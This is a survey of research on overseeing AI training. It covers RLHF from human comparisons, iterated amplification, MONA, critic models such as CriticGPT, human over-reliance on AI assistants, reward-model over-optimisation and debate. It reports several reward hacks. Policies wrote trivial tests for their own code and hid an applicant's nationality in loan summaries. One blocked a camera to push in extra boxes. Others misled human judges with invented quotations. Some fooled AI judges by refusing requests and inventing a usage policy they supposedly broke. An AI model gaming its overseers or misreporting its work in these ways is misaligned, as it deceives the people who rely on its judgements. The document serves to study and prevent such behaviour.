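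With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat imitation in seven of the nine games, and it reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, so the demonstrations did not limit its performance as they would in pure imitation. But weak demonstrations could make policies worse. The tester played Enduro rather poorly, and policies did better there without the tester's demonstrations. In Breakout, the best players tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. The tester didn't do this, so automatically preferring the tester's clips lowered the score.

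In Private Eye, by contrast, adding comparisons to imitation made the policy much worse unless the researchers also used the automatic labels.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Although the reward model was already good when training began, the new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

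The same loopholes could appear during normal training, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Otherwise, once a policy began to exploit an error, the oracle marked clips of the exploit as worse, and training on those judgements corrected the reward model.

That repair depends on an overseer who recognises the exploit as bad, as the oracle always does because it reads the true score.

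### Amplification with a hand-written decomposition

The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification also used a program in place of the person, but this program split questions into subquestions. Christiano and colleagues chose five tasks with simple recursive solutions. In each, M received a set of facts, such as a list of roads between towns, and answered questions about them.

| Task | What M had to answer | How the program split the question | Times the program was needed |
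|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of one shuffle | Halve the number of repeats | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Ask for the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Pattern sum | The total of a function over all strings that fit a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
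| Labelled groups | The label of the group that contains a given point | Move to a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, for example, the program queries M for the item's position after six. It then queries M for where an item starting from that position would be after another six, and looks up the effect of one more shuffle. M learns to give the final position directly. The program can look up single facts like this, but neither it nor M receives feedback on whether an answer about 13 shuffles is right.

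The program sometimes did more than split a question into parts. For the shortest path, it gets a promising first step from M and a second suggestion either from M or at random, then keeps whichever is closer to the destination according to M. William_S had argued that a person inside Amp(M) could search for the best answer and so make imitation resemble approval training, and this program does a little of that searching.

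M was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and small errors could compound. If M answers questions about six shuffles correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the program answers questions about 13 shuffles correctly about 90% of the time. The loop still worked because the program can answer the easiest questions without M. Training also started with small problems and moved to larger ones whenever M could predict at least 85% of the amplified system's answers.

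The same kind of model also worked when trained directly on the correct answers, but this took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification used the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times. The human predictor, the second model that learns to split questions as the person would, supplied the rest of the training data. Amplification took modestly more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question.

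Matching direct supervision is the best result one could hope for, since amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. Amplification came close, which showed that the loop can be stable even though M is always learning from a changing version of itself. But the program never split a question badly, so the experiments tested how errors pass from level to level only in the most favourable case.

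### Hacks that take two steps

More recent experiments test MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), in which each step earns only its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. In two experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to write weak tests for its own programs and to covertly include an applicant's nationality in a loan summary, and MONA prevented both behaviours.

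MONA's overseer need not be amplified. In these two tasks, it was a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model the researchers were training. The experiments therefore test the short horizon that MONA shares with approval-based amplification, not whether help from M improves the overseer.

The programming hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods produced fairly competent programs, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning already wrote narrower tests. When asked for a program to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text, it tested only single words. By about 500 steps it was repeating one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, the test was a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later, its programs returned a fixed value regardless of the input. The narrow tests appeared before there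 was any sign of hacking in the training curves, so someone reading the outputs might have noticed the problem earlier than someone watching the scores.

It is less obvious why the myopic model did not write trivial tests too. The instructions told the overseer to score tests only for validity and correctness, and a trivial test can be both. Lindner guessed in an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) that the overseer also slightly favoured thorough tests, as a person might. The researchers did not try an overseer that scored only correctness. If he is right, the result depends on the overseer having at least a mild preference for good work, even if it cannot say what is wrong with the alternative.

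### What the loan model had learned

In the loan task, the model earned 1 for each decision that matched the biased data and −1 for each that didn't. An honest model could rely on the applicant's cash flow, which gives the matching decision 70% of the time, for an average reward of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA reached a reward of about 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning earned well above that. Because the data allowed no other way to exceed 0.4, the extra reward was evidence of hacking.

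In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality, so the model gained reward for mentioning it. The model still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it, which suggests that the penalty was not why it hid nationality. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to bring up nationality in a loan decision, so training led it to the indirect method first.

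The researchers also tested whether the hack needed two coordinated steps by giving the model's summaries to a frozen model that had never taken part in the training. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the trained model's own, so a slanted summary alone was enough. Later, the trained model gained a growing advantage over the frozen one because it had learned to interpret the hints in its own summaries.

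Farquhar and colleagues tried to find a third hack but failed. They had two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried out signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to show willingness to pay more than usual and 0.01 to show the opposite. But they settled on honest bidding under both kinds of training, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to problems in the learning set-up.

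### Blocking the camera

The third successful test, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer sequences of steps. An agent moves boxes around a grid of 16 squares, earning 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and losing 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two into the hole.

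The overseer was again a program. The researchers trained a separate policy on the reward they really wanted, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first. They then calculated how much reward this honest policy would go on to earn from any position, and used that number as the approval. With s for the current position, a for the agent's move and V for the honest policy's expected future reward, the agent picks the move that maximises

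r(s, a) + V(next position)

If the honest policy could deliver a box in six steps, it would earn 0.94. Blocking the camera gains nothing by this measure, because the honest policy would never exploit the blocked camera and each step of the detour lowers the reward by 0.01. An agent that adds up its own future rewards does gain from blocking the camera, because it earns 1.85 if it can then deliver two boxes in 15 steps.

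Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that follows the formula perfectly earns at least as much reward as the policy behind V, because at every position it takes the best available step, which may be better than the one that policy would take. If that policy is already optimal, so is the agent. This result addresses the worry that a MONA agent can only imitate its overseer because it is limited by the overseer's foresight.

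Myopic training could also undo an existing hack. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took from scratch. This makes it less likely that MONA had succeeded only because its agents never found the hack.

The safe horizon depended on how many steps the hack took. In a version with translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to block the camera. Designers of real systems won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess a low number.

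### The price of a short horizon

In all three successful tests, the reward lost under MONA was reward the policy should not have had. The programs were better, the loan decisions ignored nationality, and one box went into the hole. These tasks can't show how much useful ingenuity the method would lose, because they contain no good strategy that the overseer fails to understand. Measuring that loss would require a realistic task in which some surprising strategies are excellent and others are hacks. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because the language models available when they began were too weak as agents. He expected the work to be much easier by mid-2025.

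When MONA is combined with amplification, the overseer has more help and can forecast more accurately. This is usually an advantage, but Farquhar and colleagues warn against approval that simply passes on a powerful forecast of the reward. If the overseer of the loan task consulted a prediction market, the traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning how the model would get it. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. A person using amplification should therefore ask the assistants why a step is sensible as well as how much reward will follow.

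*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up, has begun to replace the ideal overseer with a learned one. It trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent trained with MONA and ideal approval also never hacked, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of attempts and behaving as intended in 7.7%.

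This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognise.

### Where people differed from the program

Ibarz and colleagues used their oracle to narrow down the causes of failure. With an oracle, a bad result means that either the reward model has not learned the comparisons or the policy has not learned to maximise the reward. When a person judges, they may also have mislabelled clips or wanted something other than the game's score.

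Both sets of Atari experiments included human judges, so people can be roughly compared with the oracle. In 2017, human comparisons on the robotics tasks ranged from half as useful as the oracle's to equally useful. On the Atari games, training with human comparisons often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer comparisons from the oracle. On Q\*bert, policies trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing. People did better than the oracle at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In Enduro, random driving rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards doing so, and their policy beat one trained on the true score.

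The same helpfulness backfired in 2018, when contractors tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped the policy in repetitive, useless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore further. People also penalised the character's death in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game's score does not. Human comparisons gave clearly worse results than the oracle's in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and better results only in Beam Rider.

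A program with random errors would not have revealed any of this, because the contractors' errors followed a pattern. The noisy overseers in Camera Dropbox had the same limitation, because they added random amounts to the correct approval. Lindner described this to Filan as a fairly benign kind of error. A person who misunderstands a task makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a policy can learn to rely on it.

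The amplification experiments leave even more untested, because no person took part in them. Christiano and colleagues state that their results provide no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real tasks into parts, or whether a model could learn such messy divisions.

Even the human judges in the Atari experiments had an easy job, since most people can tell within seconds which of two clips of Pong shows better play. But the publisher's judges would have to work out whether a summary omits the main finding of a report they have not read. If a program could do that, the publisher would not need the judges, so only experiments with people can show whether AI assistants would help the judges.

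## Experiments with human judges

Most experiments with human judges date from 2021 to 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones. They tested how easily a trained policy could mislead a person working alone, and whether an AI assistant helped the person judge better.

### Misleading judges who work alone

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested unaided judges on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,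 and they could run it on their own tests.

For each task, the judges assessed answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning. They did not know which version had written each answer. In all three training runs, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

| Training run | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
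| Reading, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first run, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

For the reading task, the reward came from reward models fitted to the judgements of people other than these judges, in one case users of a public website who compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the policy received the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The policy learned to exploit both substitutes for human judgement, and the same methods then worked on the human judges.

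After training, the reading model's invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. Its arguments also supported one answer consistently, whereas the earlier version's sometimes switched from one answer to the other. Wrong programs passed all the tests the students wrote, and became harder to read. The students spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the earlier programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes.

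In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a problem in the training code that seriously weakens the reading results. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy saw it. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing.

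Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also used a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two experiments.

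Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They said that many developers cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long article either. The second point has some merit, since the publisher's judges, who have not read the inquiry's report, are in the same position. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy. Without the story, a policy usually can't give an honest, well-supported answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would favour such an answer if the policy could give one.

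The programming result is less affected. The code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after training, but the evidence is limited to ten students and one small model.

### Judging a book without reading it

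In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Filan that ordinary human feedback would not scale, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to get round this problem, using a system that summarises novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Its task resembles the publisher's, but with novels instead of inquiry reports.

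1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarises each passage.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result. This gives about 20 summaries, each covering a longer stretch of the book.
4. The process repeats, usually twice more, until one summary covers the whole book.

At each step the model also receives summaries of earlier parts of the book. People trained it at every level, either by writing a summary or by comparing two of the model's. They worked only from the short text given to the model, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of data would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had come from people who had read the whole book.

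The study also compared demonstrations with feedback for the same amount of labour. On single passages, a model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. It also needed about a third less labour, because people made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries, so 10,000 of each took as much time as about 13,300 demonstrations. This supports the assumption that judging takes less work than producing, at least for a page of text that any reader can judge. The comparisons were most useful once the model had already learned from several thousand demonstrations.

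To test the finished system, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Their average rating was well below that of the human summaries, and many read like a list of events.

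Some errors came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. People judging higher-level summaries could not correct such mistakes, because they were told to compare each summary only with the summaries it was built from. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors.

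More training at the higher levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it.

The study combines parts of all three schemes. Wu and colleagues describe it as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They say it is also a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. They first trained the model to imitate human summaries, then continued training with a reward model. As in approval-based amplification, the same model provided the help and received the training, and each summary earned reward only for its own quality, regardless of its effect on the summaries above it. The results therefore can't show which scheme works best. They also can't show how much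 the help improved people's judgement, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on the judgements of people who had read the books.

### Finding flaws with a critic

When a critic comments on an answer, the person judging it can still check the original text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting.

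For each question, the researchers collected three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. One reviewer looked for flaws in each summary without help, and another had eight critiques from the model. The reviewers had no time limit.

Reviewers who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone, in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for those working alone.

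To check whether the longer lists came from people accepting bad criticisms, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries whether the criticisms were valid and whether reviewers had found the planted flaw. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the extra criticisms were not noticeably worse. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, which is still less than half.

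In an earlier trial, reviewers listed an average of 0.74 flaws with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

A reward model usually needs people to choose between two outputs, which is a somewhat different task from listing flaws. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people make such choices, using the combined opinion of five unaided people as the ground truth. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from critiques written by the model was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped this task because measuring an effect would have taken much more labour.

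#### Flaws the model detects but doesn't mention

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. To find out whether models also detect flaws they don't mention, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers and then chose between them in two ways. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged how serious the criticism was. If the scores lead to better choices, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out.

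For summaries, the scores led to better choices than the critiques did, and this gap did not shrink as models got larger. The gap was similar for a logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and a reading test, possibly because a program with access to the correct answers judged them.

Part of the gap may have a harmless cause, such as a model recognising a careless writer's style without having found any particular mistake. But the result also fits the worry behind the obfuscated arguments problem, that an assistant may detect that something is wrong but be unable to show a person where.

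#### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT by reinforcement learning on people's judgements of its critiques, and tested it on real programming requests to ChatGPT. To get difficult examples, they paid contractors to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code. The same contractors then judged critiques of that code, so the judges already knew what a good critique should find.

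CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, but 63% of the time when the errors were ChatGPT's own.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage on that test. However, the contractors had been asked to choose bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed.

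CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues could change how many it reported by making its critiques longer or shorter, but longer critiques caught more real bugs and also contained more imaginary ones. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

In another condition, reviewers edited a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and much more thorough than reviews people wrote alone. They contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the purely human ones.

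The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

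Comparing the two percentages does not isolate the effect of the critique, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and they may have been worse to begin with. There was also no ground truth to show whether the reviewers had noticed a real problem or been persuaded of one that didn't exist.

### Too much trust in the assistant

An assistant causes *over-reliance* when people follow it into mistakes they would not have made alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of involving a person.

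In the most detailed test of this, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's AI model Gemini. An AI rater did the same job by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

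The AI was right 87.7% of the time, an individual person 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority reached 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the same 280 sentences, on which people were more accurate than the AI. They compared nine kinds of help with no help. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

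| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy of 79.3%, against 71.3% without help | Accuracy of 64.0%, against 61.5% without help (not a significant difference) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy of 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
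| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the version with search results and quotations improved overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right and misled them most when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. This happened even though the instructions warned people that the verdict could be wrong.

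In a follow-up, 264 people checked sentences with the help of search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. The AI decided the rest, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. People decided only about one sentence in seven, so a 13-point gain on those sentences raised overall accuracy by just two points.

Some of that gain may come from practice, because the 71.3% without help came from the first round and the follow-up later drew on the same pool of people. In a third round, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The comparison between 69.3% and 73.3% is more reliable because those groups worked at the same time.

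By the third round, with about 470 people in each group, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without help. Help designed for beginners can therefore become harmful as they improve. An overseer in any of the three schemes would probably also make many judgements and gain practice.

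One form of assistance thus improved people's judgement, while others caused over-reliance. For recursive reward modelling, the result suggests asking assistants for evidence before opinions. In imitative amplification, it matters whether the person checks M's replies to subquestions or copies them into the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly found that a critic helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

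### From better judgements to better policies

None of these studies follows a person through several rounds in which the assistant and the policy improve together. Most compare judgments made with and without help from an assistant of fixed ability. Jain and colleagues varied what people saw, but the same AI produced all of it.

Saunders and colleagues come closest to testing whether assistants keep up with the policies they help to judge as models improve. They found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. If this trend continued, assistants would keep up. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect it to continue, and did not know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique.

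No one tested a second level of help, such as an assistant that helps people judge a critic. McAleese and colleagues call critiques only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know when another step would become useful or whether it would work.

Only Wu and colleagues trained a policy on assisted judgements. The other studies of assistance measured the judgements but did not train a policy on them. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but pointed out that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

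A hypothetical example shows why consistency matters. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, and the judge always accepts good answers. Unaided judges miss 30% of flaws, at random. Judges with a critic miss 10%, but the flaws they miss are always fabricated quotations, which the critic never flags.

| | Average reward without the critic | Average reward with the critic |
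|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with an invented quotation | 0.3 | 1 |
| Answer with any other flaw | 0.3 | 0 |

The critic makes the judges more accurate on ordinary answers, but it also removes the penalty for inventing quotations. Without the critic, good answers get a higher reward than any flawed answer, so training discourages every kind of flaw. If inventing a quotation is easier than finding a real one, a policy trained with the critic may come to do it all the time, and the assisted judges would then accept most of its flawed answers.

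Tests on ordinary outputs can therefore overstate how well an assistant will work during training. The misleading summaries that Saunders and colleagues used are a harder test, but the people who wrote them did not adapt to the critic.

A direct test would be to train one policy on assisted judgements and another on unaided ones, then check both against the ground truth. McAleese and colleagues described such a comparison as the ideal evaluation but considered it too expensive to run.

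## Training language models against weaker AI judges

The test that McAleese and colleagues found too expensive becomes affordable when an AI judge replaces the person. A weak language model stands in for the limited human, and researchers train a stronger model, the policy, on its verdicts. They keep the known answers out of the training and use them to check whether the policy is getting better at the task or at fooling the judge.

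### Over-optimising a learned reward

The design grew out of experiments on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and optimised a policy against the smaller models.

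The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *over-optimisation*. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. In *best-of-n sampling*, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite, the results fitted

true score = d × (α − β × d)

and in reinforcement learning they fitted

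true score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors start to lower it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n sampling, the true score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the score is back to 0. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

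Random error explains only part of this. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then only about one point better than average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. If the noise is normally distributed, it slows progress but never reverses it. For the true score to fall, there must be other kinds of error, such as errors that are larger on the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

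Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a policy close to its starting point, did not improve the true score that a policy could reach at a given distance from that point. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

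They found no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is independent of the others, that

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit, and more comparisons raise it very slowly. Ignoring constants, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

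In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The model that defined the truth also produced the labels, so the limit applies even to an overseer with no systematic faults. Collecting more judgements is therefore a slow way to make a reward safe to optimise, and consistent mistakes by the overseer make the problem worse.

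### Judges that reason before they score

A language model can also judge answers directly, and can reason before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to predict them. Some judges scored answers immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning.

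Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the large model about equally well on ordinary answers. But policies trained against the judges without reasoning showed the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found, in which the reward rises while the true score falls. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from both those judges and the large model.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and add an assessment stating that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled not only the small judge but also the large model and GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. A small Llama model using this strategy beat the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, and ranked above much stronger models.

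A stronger AI judge is a poor substitute for the truth, because a trick that fools the weaker judge may also fool the stronger one. The ordinary accuracy test was misleading too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly found that, before training started, a measure of the policy's exposure to each loophole predicted far better than the judge's general accuracy which one the policy would exploit.

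A loophole also does no harm if the policy never finds it. In one check, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer written without the usual box around the result. A policy not seeded with such answers wrote only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. In another run, the policy began exploiting the judge after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

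Chance can affect whether a model learns to mislead its judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used one model as both policy and judge on school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, with no significant change in the share that were correct. In those runs, the judge came to accept 75% to 82% of wrong answers, up from 54%. The other two runs did not show this problem.

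### Debate as a training method

Kenton and colleagues give the judge an opponent's criticism to read. They let the policy choose its own answer and measure whether its answers improve. The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instead assigned each debater a side, so a debater had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. That trains a model to argue, but not to choose a good answer.

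Their policy is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks are hard competition mathematics problems. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. Training repeats this loop:

1. The policy, acting as *solver*, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
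2. The same policy, acting as *critic*, reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
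5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy in both roles. The judge stays fixed.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver against the judge without a critic, and against the true answers. They explain in their commentary that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

#### Measuring the hacking

The researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers by means of the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

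MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. Later in training, 70 are still correct, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The MCC has dropped to 0.33, a sign of reward hacking, even though the rise in accepted solutions from 69% to 93% makes training look successful.

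#### What happened to accuracy

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important. On a task without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop.

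The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, but only one run used true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic really raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

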